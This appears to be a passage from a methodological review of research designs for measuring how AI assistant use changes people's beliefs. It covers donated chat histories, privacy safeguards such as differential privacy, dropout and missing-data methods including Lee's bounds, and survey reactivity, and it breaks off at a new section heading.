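Software can record when people use apps and websites without recording any text. Wang and colleagues logged which apps and websites 589 phone users and 851 desktop users visited over six months, and for how long. They also surveyed the users monthly about loneliness. On desktop computers, lonely people opened social media more often each day than people who weren't lonely (3.72 sessions against 3.11), a difference that few could have reported themselves. A log like this would show that Dora spent twelve minutes on ChatGPT at ten past nine, but not whether she asked about reactors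 or something else.

Researchers can record every word when participants use an interface run by the study. *ChatBench* (2025) replaced each participant's recruitment ID with a random ten-character code and used GPT-4o to search the conversations for personal data. GPT-4o flagged only 3 of 823 participants. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of conversations in ordinary ChatGPT histories. The *ChatBench* participants were working through test questions, so they had little reason to share personal details. Researchers may learn little from transcripts with so little personal data about the conversations that change people's beliefs, and some users write differently when they know someone is watching.

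### Donated histories

In data donation, people obtain their own records from a company and pass them to researchers. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and asked them to use their right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Half the participants lived in the United States, where OpenAI's export tool also works. Participants received $5 for their conversations and $2 for a survey. The researchers did not collect the file with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

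The result was 825,672 exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. Most participants had written these messages long before they heard of the study. The histories also record changes in the assistant that users might not notice. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which participants followed a ChatGPT suggestion about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. ChatGPT's messages also became more humanlike, with phrases such as "I am glad", while the way participants addressed it changed little. If an update like this arrives during a study, people's beliefs may change because the assistant changed, even if they use it exactly as before.

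*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses the same collection and adds that the histories show when ChatGPT stored a fact about its user for later conversations. Researchers could therefore check whether an assistant had stored facts about someone's politics before it discussed an election with them.

Karnam and colleagues surveyed participants only once, about their chatbot use and background. A chat history can reach back three years, but researchers can't go back and ask what the user believed then. To study belief change, they would have to survey people, wait, survey them again and then collect the conversations from the weeks in between.

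Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. All did paid online microtasks and were willing to sell their history, and two thirds were men. The histories miss anyone who mainly uses Gemini or the assistant in WhatsApp. The histories can also be incomplete. In interviews for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students mentioned using temporary chats and two mentioned deleting old ones. People probably hide their most personal conversations first, and those may be the ones that matter most for self-image.

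Some researchers protect donors by keeping no record of whose history is whose. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) used this approach with full histories donated by 36 students, and kept no demographic data either. The precaution is sensible for a study of what students ask, but it would ruin a study of belief change, because nobody could match a conversation about, say, power stations to the donor's belief ratings before and after it.

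A data company can link people's chat histories to their survey answers without telling researchers who they are. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories obtained through Measure Protocol, a company that pays people for their data, and its researchers never learned who the donors were. If such a company also sent out the belief surveys, it could deliver each person's history and answers under the same code.

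### What companies can see

Companies have far more conversations than any study of donated chats. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project by OpenAI and MIT. Software labelled over 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or expressing self-doubt, without any human reading them. The conversations came from two groups of ChatGPT voice mode users, a random sample and very heavy users. A pop-up survey collected 4,076 answers, which OpenAI linked to the labels through its internal user IDs.

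The combined analysis was much smaller, at around 400 users, because it required both a completed survey and a history that was more than 80% in English. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend showed affection towards it and sought its support more often. This suggests that the labels are at least partly valid, but a single survey, mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, could not show whether anyone's beliefs had changed. OpenAI also knew little about its users and did not even know their gender.

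Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used logs, without a survey, to follow 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Over that period, the share of simple factual questions among all users fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, and people wrote more complex messages. Most of the shift came from newcomers with different habits rather than from people learning to use the assistant. Individual users hardly changed. Message complexity, for example, rose by about half in the whole population but by only 6–10% within individual histories.

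In donated histories, however, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which people express themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more over about three years, and that it also grew within individual users. Six months may be too short to see such a change, and Copilot users may differ from people who sell their ChatGPT history. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that their averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. Their result still suggests that, for a month-long study, a week or two of records describes a person's usual habits fairly well.

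Usage logs can't show how people's habits with an assistant affect them. If Dora asks about reactors every week, she may be changing her mind, looking for support for a view she already holds, or helping her son with his homework.

### Consent, law and other people

Only Dora can agree to share her history, but it also contains information about other people. If she asks her assistant to soften a payment reminder to a client who is late because he is ill, her history then includes health information about a man who has never heard of the study. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges. The GDPR protects these people too, since it covers any information about an identifiable person.

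Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, and political or religious beliefs. Researchers need a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to use such data. A study of political beliefs collects this data in both its questionnaires and its transcripts. Karnam and colleagues obtained explicit consent and approval from an ethics board, stored the histories on secure servers, and promised to delete them within three years of the project's end.

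OpenAI analysed its logs under its general data policy, but asked participants in the 28-day trial for informed consent. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Few people who accept a product's terms of use are likely to expect a study of their self-doubt, even if only software reads their words.

Removing names doesn't make a chat history anonymous. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, took the histories of 1,057 donors, removed every message in which people stated their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, and asked a language model to guess the donors' traits from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender, so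 sharing a shorter extract offers little protection. The model relied on stereotypes, mistaking half of the women for men and failing to identify anyone aged 45 or over as belonging to that age group.

Guessing someone's country reveals much less than finding their name, but a colleague might recognise Dora from a history that mentions bookkeeping, a power cut and a son at school.

Participants may also want to withdraw their data later. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that the researchers could not delete a history on request, because they kept no link between people and data. This protects donors from exposure but takes away their control over what they have donated. Researchers who keep a code for each person can delete a history and match it to survey answers, provided they store the key linking codes to people separately and securely.

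Finally, companies decide what outsiders can study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose ChatGPT because its export tool provides a complete, dated history. Hicke and Tomlinson could not release the Copilot conversations, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection from a free chatbot whose users agree to share their chats. WildChat users resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Most WildChat users appear only once, however, and Karnam and colleagues found that just 837 of the 2.6 million had 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Public data are therefore a poor replacement for company logs in a study of change over time.

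### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to clean a history before it leaves the user's device. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a script on each donor's computer remove names and contact details before the upload. Researchers lose little by this, but Zaman and Garimella's results show that much private information remains. A stricter script could label each conversation on the device, for example as "argued for nuclear power", and upload only the labels. Researchers would then never read about a client's illness, but they also couldn't check a label against the conversation or add a new one later.

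Labels contain errors wherever the software runs. Karnam and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgments in 50 conversations and found that the labels were right about 77% of the time on average. Some questions are hard for people too. When Hicke and Tomlinson each judged whether an assistant had completed its user's task, they agreed on only 62% of conversations, partly because some users had just typed "Hi".

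Labels that are 77% accurate can be useless for finding something rare. Suppose an assistant argues for a political position in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and software labels conversations correctly 77% of the time, whether or not they contain such an argument. The software will flag about 39 of the 50, but also about 219 of the other 950, so 85% of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

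Long conversations cause a further problem. In the 28-day trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as emotional if the software flagged any message in it. If 1% of neutral messages trigger a false alarm, a neutral conversation of 10 messages has a 10% chance of counting as emotional, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted score, the chance of finding at least one flag among K messages drawn at random:

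1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages, m is the number the software flagged, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If the software flagged one of 100 messages and K = 10, the score is 0.10 instead of 1. After this adjustment, the heaviest users scored relatively lower, but the overall pattern remained.

Another safeguard is to publish results only for groups. Hicke and Tomlinson report no results for groups of fewer than 200 users. In Anthropic's system Clio, a language model summarises each conversation without private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and releases only descriptions of large groups. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says the privacy this provides is hard to measure exactly, because it depends on the model following its instructions.

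Their own system adds random noise to obtain a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any possible set of results E, the system M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The published results must therefore be almost as likely with Dora's conversation as without it. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy and more noise. Liu and colleagues tested how many of the topics in a summary made without privacy guarantees their system could still find:

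| Privacy | ε for grouping conversations | ε for choosing keywords | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The individual summaries stayed readable, and a language model even preferred them to those made without privacy guarantees, but coverage shrank from about 3,700 groups to 300. Even the "high" setting is less strict than its name suggests. Including the noise added to group sizes, its total ε is at least 4, which allows a result to be 55 times as likely with a conversation as without it.

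Noise distorts results much less when researchers only count something they defined in advance. At ε = 1, a count of conversations needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly matters if the count is 500. But that much noise hides only a single conversation, as *Urania* does, not everything one person has written. Karnam and colleagues' participants had 461 conversations each on average, and hiding all of an average participant's conversations would take 461 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 650. Researchers can avoid this by counting people instead of conversations, because each person then adds at most one to the total.

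Google has used this approach on real logs. For *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), its analysts studied how people create and edit images with AI, without being able to view any image or conversation. Software answered multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and the analysts saw only noisy totals. A company could use the same method to check whether its assistant had favoured one side of a political issue. But totals can't be matched to one person's ratings, so to connect the result to changed beliefs, the company would also have to survey the users and match their ratings to their conversations itself.

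### Reading every conversation or none

In the French trial of daily personal conversations, the researchers read none of them. This let participants use any tool and kept their friends' secrets out of the data. But the researchers have only participants' own reports to show whether the AI tools encouraged them to dwell on their grievances.

In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, software analysed all 31,857 conversations with the participants' consent. Phang and colleagues found that messages in the text version showed more signs of emotion than those in even the voice version designed to be engaging, the opposite of what readers would have assumed without the transcripts. Collecting the transcripts required participants to use accounts set up for the study, so the records omit anything they asked another assistant.

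A large trial could combine the two approaches by inviting a random tenth of its participants to donate their conversations from the study period. About three quarters of respondents to Zhao and colleagues' follow-up shared their usage records, but those records contained no text, and fewer people would probably share their conversations. Because everyone in the trial answers the same surveys, researchers could at least check whether donors' beliefs had changed in the same way as everyone else's.

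## People who drop out and answers that go missing

A participant who refuses to share her conversations can still answer the study's final survey. If she skips the survey too, researchers have no record of what she believes at the end of the study.

Some people sign up and never start, some leave for good partway through, and others miss a prompt or a session and carry on, as most people in EMA studies do. Akbulut and colleagues lost people at every stage of their five-day trial. Of the 1,381 people who completed the intake survey, 234 never began the first conversation, including 82 whom the researchers had excluded for careless or very incomplete answers. Another 40 began the first session without finishing it, and 108 finished the first session but not all five. Anyone who missed a session had to leave the trial, whether they had lost interest or were just busy that day.

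The paper reports a dropout rate of 9.75%, measured from the 1,107 people who finished the first session. The rate is 13% if measured from everyone who began that session, and 28% if measured from the intake survey. People who left before using their assigned version of the assistant can't have left because of it, so their absence mainly limits whom the results describe. The 40 people who quit during the first conversation had already used their version and could have left because of it, but the analysis of the 992 people who completed everything excludes them.

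Some people who miss one survey return for a later one. In the AI abstinence trial by Zhao and colleagues, 125 of the 625 participants missed the survey at the end of the two weeks, but nine of them came back for the follow-up. People can also stop using the assistant but stay in the study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.ai and invited them back about a year later. Of the 439 who returned, 108 no longer used chatbots. A study that kept only current users would miss anyone who had quit because of how the chatbot affected them.

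### How many people studies lose

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also went back after a year to 149 people who had completed a five-week study of AI use. The table compares both follow-ups with studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Length | Counted from | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 1,107 who finished the first session | 90% finished all five |
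| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 625 in the trial | 80% answered the final survey |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, AI groups | 3 weeks | Everyone in these groups | 84% had all 12 conversations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, no AI | 3 weeks | Everyone in this group | 90% answered both surveys |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 1,996 who had at least one conversation | 91% reached the last day |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 who answered at least one survey | 46% answered all four |
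| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | 1,182 in the first survey | 37% returned |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | About a year | 149 who had finished five weeks | 77% returned |

The longest studies mostly lost the most people, but not always because people lost interest. In *Living with AI Companions*, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not invite them back. That explains about 95% of the loss. Leaving Prolific probably has little to do with chatbots, though the people who returned were more often single (51.9%, compared with 40.6% of the original sample). The other follow-up's 77% retention rate looks better than it is, because those 149 people had already stayed for five weeks.

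Hedrih reports that another 466 people in Folk and Dunn's panel answered three of the four surveys. The remaining third answered only one or two, too few to separate a person's usual loneliness from temporary changes in it.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that dropout did not differ significantly across conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36). A χ² of 2.05 gives p = e^(−2.05/2) = 0.36 if the test compared three groups, but 0.56 if it compared four, so the test appears to cover the three AI versions and leave out the group without AI. If the four groups were about equally large, chance would produce a gap like the one between 15.7% and 10% only about once in a hundred trials.

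The two percentages also measure different things. People in an AI group counted as lost if they missed any of 12 conversations, whereas people in the other group only had to answer two surveys to count as staying. Some of the 15.7% may still have answered the final survey. This uncertainty barely affects the comparison between the sycophantic and neutral versions, but it weakens any comparison between AI and no AI.

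### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians distinguish three cases. Suppose Dora rates her trust in the assistant every week, and her rating for week three is missing.

In the simplest case, a participant's answer is missing because the survey website crashed. The answer is missing completely at random, because the crash had nothing to do with the participant. Similarly, in one experiment by Costello and colleagues, 8 of the 26 people who dropped out had received no message from the AI because the connection failed. But when the researchers excluded everyone whose connection had failed, people assigned to argue with the AI still dropped out more often than the others (3.7%, compared with less than 1%).

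In another case, Dora rated her trust at 30 in week two and then left the study. People with low ratings leave more often, but among those who gave a 30, the leavers would have given the same answers in week three, on average, as the people who stayed. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the chance of leaving depends on the ratings already recorded.

Finally, Dora might rate her trust at 80 in week two, then lose faith in the assistant in week three when it gives her the wrong deadline for a client's tax return. She deletes the app and ignores the survey. Her answer is "missing not at random" because the loss of trust that would have lowered her rating to 20 also made her skip the survey. Other people who gave an 80 in week two still trust their assistant, so their week-three answers are a poor guide to hers.

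In symbols, let R be 1 if a person answers and 0 if not, let Y be the answer, and let X be everything the researchers have already recorded:

| Case | Chance of answering |
|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Pr(R = 1 given X and Y) = Pr(R = 1) |
| Missing at random | Pr(R = 1 given X and Y) = Pr(R = 1 given X) |
| Missing not at random | Pr(R = 1 given X and Y) still depends on Y |

Researchers can't tell from the data whether the chance of answering still depends on Y, because Y is what is missing. They can reduce the problem by asking more often. A question on the evening of the wrong deadline would have recorded Dora's 20 before she left.

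Dropout can be related to the belief under study. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested whether chatbots could make parents more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents started this part of the study but never gave the main answer, compared with 11 who received no message and 9 who read public health material. Parents who didn't finish had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start than those who did (3.57 against 3.41, or d = 0.16). The researchers can adjust for that difference because they recorded it, but they can't adjust for unrecorded reactions, such as annoyance at an argument that made some parents leave before answering.

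### Equal losses can hide different ones

Two groups can lose the same share of people and still differ in who remains. Suppose an assistant has no effect on how people rate their own writing, and each group has 100 people. In the assistant group, 20 people with a low opinion of their writing leave because comparing it with the assistant's discourages them. In the other group, 20 confident people get bored and leave.

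| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 people at 40, 50 at 60 | 50 people at 40, 50 at 60 |
| Average at the start | 50 | 50 |
| At the end | 30 people at 40, 50 at 60 | 50 people at 40, 30 at 60 |
| Average at the end | 52.5 | 47.5 |

Both groups lost 20%, and the assistant appears to raise people's opinion of their writing by 5 points.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken AI conversations, lost about 29% of its participants. The paper argues that the loss was not systematic, partly because dropout did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.064). A p-value so close to the usual threshold is poor evidence that the rates were equal. Even equal rates would not have ruled out the problem in the table.

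*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a 28-day study, checked not only how many people left each group but also when they left and whether they had differed from the others at the start. Researchers can also compare the starting scores of those who remain in each group. In the invented trial, that comparison would expose the false effect, because the remaining assistant users had rated their writing 5 points higher from the beginning.

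Comparing people who drop out with those who stay requires enough people in each group and questions asked before anyone leaves. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a diary study of doctors using a medical assistant, compared 15 people who completed the final form with 13 who did not. It found no significant differences, but acknowledges that it could have missed moderate ones. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* could not compare the two groups on its main outcome, because participants answered those questions only in the final survey. It compared them on an earlier measure of dependence on AI instead.

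### Using the answers that remain

Full-information maximum likelihood (FIML) uses every answer people gave and fills in none. Researchers choose a model of how answers in different weeks relate to one another, then find the values θ that make the recorded answers most probable:

L(θ) = f(y₁,obs; θ) × f(y₂,obs; θ) × … × f(y_n,obs; θ)

Here y_i,obs is the set of answers person i gave. If Dora left after week two, only her first two ratings enter the calculation. But if people with similar early ratings usually trust the assistant less by week three, her answers lower the estimated average for that week.

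Zhao and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both used full information maximum likelihood (FIML) to handle missing answers. This method has little information to draw on when a question appears only at the start and the end, as did Ibrahim and colleagues' questions about intellectual humility and about how people compare with the average person. Weekly questions about self-image would have provided more information about the missing final answers.

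Weighting lets the people who stay also represent similar people who left. Suppose 100 people trust the assistant in week two and 100 don't. Later, 90 people from the trusting group and 60 from the doubtful group answer the final question about nuclear power. The groups average 60 and 40 respectively, so the unweighted average is 52. Researchers divide each person's weight by their estimated chance of staying, so a trusting person counts as 1/0.9 people and a doubtful one as 1/0.6. Each group then counts as 100 people again, and the weighted average is 50.

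Weighting gives 50, which is correct if the doubtful people who left would also have averaged 40. If they would have averaged 30, the true figure is 48. When Zhao and colleagues weighted their participants, the effects stayed similar in size and direction, which is reassuring if the recorded answers explain who left.

Imputation replaces missing answers with estimates. Using the average for every missing answer makes people look more alike than they are, and using the same overall average in both groups also shrinks the difference between them. In multiple imputation, researchers instead predict each missing answer from the recorded ones, add random variation, and repeat this to make perhaps 20 complete datasets. They analyze each dataset, average the results, and widen the confidence interval to account for how much the results vary.

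FIML, weighting and ordinary multiple imputation all assume that the recorded data explain why answers are missing. Researchers can test how much a result depends on this assumption by shifting the imputed answers against the effect until it disappears. If an assistant group finishes 4 points above a comparison group with no missing answers, and 20% of the assistant group's answers are imputed, the true answers would have to average 20 points below the imputed ones to cancel the effect. Readers can then judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

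*Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which tries to account for people dropping out for reasons related to the answers they would have given. The researchers first modelled who came back, then added a term to their main analysis based on each person's estimated chance of returning. The method works best when the first model includes a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific might qualify, unless people who do many online tasks are also lonelier. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from unmeasured causes.

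### Lee's bounds

Researchers can also calculate how far uneven dropout could have distorted the result, without predicting anyone's missing answers. The economist David Lee proposed this approach in a 2009 paper on job training and wages.

Suppose 84% of people with an assistant and 90% of people without one answer the final survey, and the estimated effect is d = 0.20. Lee's method assumes here that being given an assistant may make people leave but never makes anyone stay. Of every 100 people, 84 would then answer in either group, 6 would answer only if they had no assistant, and 10 would not answer in either. The comparison group therefore contains extra people whose counterparts in the assistant group have left. Their share is

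(0.90 − 0.84) / 0.90 = 6.7%

Nobody knows which answers are theirs, so researchers try both extremes. They remove the highest 6.7% of answers from the comparison group and recalculate the effect, then put them back and remove the lowest 6.7%. If the answers follow a bell curve, removing a share p from one end moves the average by

φ(z) / (1 − p)

standard deviations, where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there. With p = 0.067, z is 1.50 and φ(z) is 0.129, so the average moves by about 0.14. The effect then lies between 0.06 and 0.34, before allowing for chance. This range applies only to the 84% who would answer in either group.

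The range gets much wider when response rates differ more between groups. At the follow-up to the abstinence trial, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered. The same rough calculation trims 14% of the two-week group and turns the 0.18 rise in feeling competent into a range from −0.08 to 0.44. The true effect is unlikely to be at either end, because that would require all the extra respondents to have given extreme answers. Still, this rise is the clearest sign of a changed self-image in these trials, and it depends partly on who answered the follow-up.

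*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, reports bounds that account for uneven dropout. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 points, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so uneven dropout alone could not explain the harm. On another, the estimate was 0.77, with bounds of −1.58 and 1.90, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

Monotonicity, the assumption that assignment pushes everyone the same way, either towards answering or away from it, may also be wrong. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) writes it as S_i(1) ≥ S_i(0) for every person i, where S_i is 1 if the person would answer and the number in brackets shows whether they receive the treatment. The inequality can be reversed for everyone, as in the example above, but its direction can't differ between people.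 In the abstinence trial, the chance to earn $80 probably kept some people in the two-week group, while two weeks without AI may have led others to drop out.

*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) allows an assistant to raise dropout among some kinds of people and lower it among others. If an assistant keeps lonely people in a study but drives busy ones out, researchers can trim the assistant group among the lonely and the comparison group among the busy. Data collected before the trial can also narrow the range. If starting scores explain half the variation in final scores, trimming among people with similar starting scores would narrow the range from 0.06–0.34 to about 0.10–0.30. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) relaxes monotonicity, the assumption that the assistant affects everyone's dropout in the same direction, and narrows the range with an assumption about the shape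 of the distribution of answers.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, 2026) expected to lose 20% of their French participants and planned to calculate Lee's bounds to check their main results. Small differences in response rates between groups matter in a trial designed to detect effects of 0.06 standard deviations. If 80% of one group and 81% of the other answered, trimming the highest or lowest answers from the second group to equalize the rates would move the estimate by about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction, half the size of such an effect.

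### Keeping people in

Researchers can prevent some of these losses. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues spread a $10 bonus over three weeks. Regular payments give people a reason to continue even if they have already missed part of the study. Akbulut and colleagues kept each session open for 22 hours and sent three reminders. None of these trials tested its payments or reminders against an alternative, so it is unclear how much they helped.

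Kirk and colleagues let participants in their trial miss one session a week. Only 78.6% completed every session, so removing people after a single absence could have shrunk the sample by about a fifth.

Payments can also cause more people to drop out of one group than another. In the abstinence trial, people in the one-day group had earned their whole bonus after a day, while the others had to keep going for two weeks to earn theirs. Both groups received the same pay for the surveys, but a larger payment for the final survey might have kept more of the one-day group in the trial.

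People may drop out because of the assistant itself. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, 18 people did not finish six weeks with an exercise chatbot, and the researchers suspect that its repetitive conversations were one reason. Researchers should still invite people who stop using an assistant to the final survey, and pay them the same for answering it, because their opinions are part of the assistant's effect, as Dora's is after the wrong deadline.

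A run-in period can also reduce dropout. People try the study's tasks before random assignment, and only those who keep up continue. Akbulut and colleagues' intake survey worked a little like a run-in period. It took a typical participant 26 minutes, and 152 people whom the researchers had not excluded never started the first conversation.

A run-in makes the comparison between groups safer but narrows the population it describes. Suppose 70% of volunteers are patient and their beliefs shift by 2 points after a month with an assistant, while the other 30% are impatient and their beliefs shift by 8. The average effect is 3.8 points. If the run-in removes all the impatient volunteers, the measured effect will be 2 points, even if nobody drops out afterwards.

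## How being studied changes the answers

By the end of a study, a participant may have answered the same question about nuclear power a dozen times. This repetition can itself change her answers, an effect called reactivity, and researchers may mistake the change for an effect of the assistant.

### Questions that sharpen an opinion

A participant may never have decided what she thinks about nuclear power until she had to rate her view on a questionnaire. Afterwards, she may start noticing news about reactors or thinking of herself as someone who has doubts about them.

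Psychologists have mostly tested this idea on behaviour and call the result the question-behaviour effect. They ask a random group of people about, say, flu vaccination, leave another group alone, and compare how many in each group get vaccinated. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests in which people said what they intended or expected to do. The questions made people somewhat more likely to do it (d = 0.24). Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found a much smaller effect of 0.06 standard deviations in 43 randomized trials with more than 100,000 people.

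Even that figure may be too high. The 37 trials without a preregistered plan averaged 0.09, while the six with one averaged −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Miles and colleagues also found other signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Results varied a good deal among the six preregistered trials, so asking questions may still have an effect in some settings.

Getting vaccinated takes some effort, and an opinion might change more easily. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, measured something closer to a belief. They prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week to rate their mood. Three times a day, the students also said how easy that rating had been and how certain they were of it. Their average mood did not change, but the combined score for ease and certainty rose by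 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. If questions about a belief work the same way, they could make people more confident without changing their position, and a study might wrongly attribute the increase to the assistant.

Students who received nine prompts a day did not gain significantly more certainty than those who received three. But both groups answered the certainty questions equally often, and no group went without prompts, so certainty might have risen for another reason.

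### Learning the questionnaire

Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning for changes that come from taking part in repeated surveys. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes an experiment with a panel of American adults. After a survey about news in November 2019, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 people who would get no more questions on the subject until August 2020. They invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August, 57% of the people who had not been sent the extra surveys said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 50% of those who had been invited to them.

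Participants may have lost interest in the news, or only changed how they answered. Pew Research Center thinks they became more honest, since people often exaggerate habits that make them look good and may stop once they trust the researchers. Fatigue or haste could produce the same result, and nobody recorded how much news participants actually followed.

Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, did have such a record. For a week, 315 adults wore a motion sensor and answered five prompts a day about how long they had been active. The researchers randomly assigned them to report on either the previous two hours or the previous five minutes. The sensors registered little change over the week, but the two-hour reports drifted:

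| Minutes of activity overestimated, per hour | First day | Fourth day | Seventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the previous two hours | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Reports on the previous five minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

The five-minute reports were less accurate but showed no significant drift. A constant exaggeration is less of a problem in a study of change because it cancels out when researchers subtract one day's report from another's.

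In a study of assistants, usage logs can replace the motion sensor. If people report less and less use while their logs stay level, only their reporting has changed. Researchers have no similar instrument for checking what people say they believe.

The available evidence suggests that panel conditioning has fairly little effect on opinions. When Pew Research Center compared people who had joined its panel in different years, none of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference in whether they identified with a major party. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) found that newcomers chose "don't know" more often than experienced respondents, but found no systematic effect on the preferences people did express.

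NORC, a research organisation with its own American panel, also reports minor effects at most, probably limited to situations such as asking the same questions repeatedly. Conditioning could be stronger in studies of belief change, because they repeat their questions and return to a handful of topics, whereas these panels cover many.

### Watching oneself

People who have to report a habit may change it. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later ones. If Dora has to log every conversation with her assistant, she may use it less, or use it on evenings when she would otherwise have forgotten to.

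Surveys may also act as reminders. In October 2018, 76% of Pew Research Center's newest panel members said they had registered to vote, compared with 82% of those who had joined in 2014. Newcomers reported lower rates in other years too, which suggests that joining the panel led some people to register. But nobody randomly assigned people to join early or late, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

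Most of the EMA studies that Ottenstein and colleagues reviewed found no reactivity in outcomes such as pain, stress and attitudes. A few found increases in alcohol use or, among teenagers, in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those exceptions matter for studies that would ask vulnerable young people about their moods and chatbot conversations several times a day.

*Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* followed 132 people for a year after they had deliberately lost weight. They answered 1,062 random prompts on average, and those who answered more did not report different eating habits. But everyone answered at least 673, so the study can't show how people would have eaten with no prompts at all. More frequent prompts also seem not to change the pattern of people's answers. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, the moods of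 people who received nine prompts a day varied about as much as those of people who received three.

Reactivity looks small overall, but the effects of assistants may be small too. The French trial of daily personal conversations was designed to detect differences of 0.06 standard deviations, the same size as the average question-behaviour effect.

### Guessing the purpose

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. A study's questions can reveal its purpose. In three of their four surveys, Guingrich and Graziano asked chatbot users whether Replika was conscious and whether it had harmed or helped their relationships, so participants could easily have guessed what interested the researchers.

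Some participants have a motive to slant their answers. In *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) note that people who know which treatment they are getting may exaggerate its benefits because they want it to be more widely available. A person who is fond of an AI companion and worries that somebody will restrict it has a similar motive.

Researchers can hide which version of an assistant participants have. Ibrahim and colleagues did this, and Akbulut and colleagues revealed the versions only after the trial. Participants still know whether they have an assistant at all, but researchers can disguise the final survey as an unrelated study, as Kim and colleagues did with their follow-up about political chatbots.

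Researchers could also measure demand effects by telling one random group that they expect the assistant to raise confidence, another that they expect it to lower confidence, and the rest nothing. If the first two groups give similar answers, participants' guesses about the study's purpose probably matter little. This wouldn't necessarily require lying. The French trial began with two opposite predictions, so its researchers could truthfully have told each of the first two groups about one of them.

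### Writing for a reader

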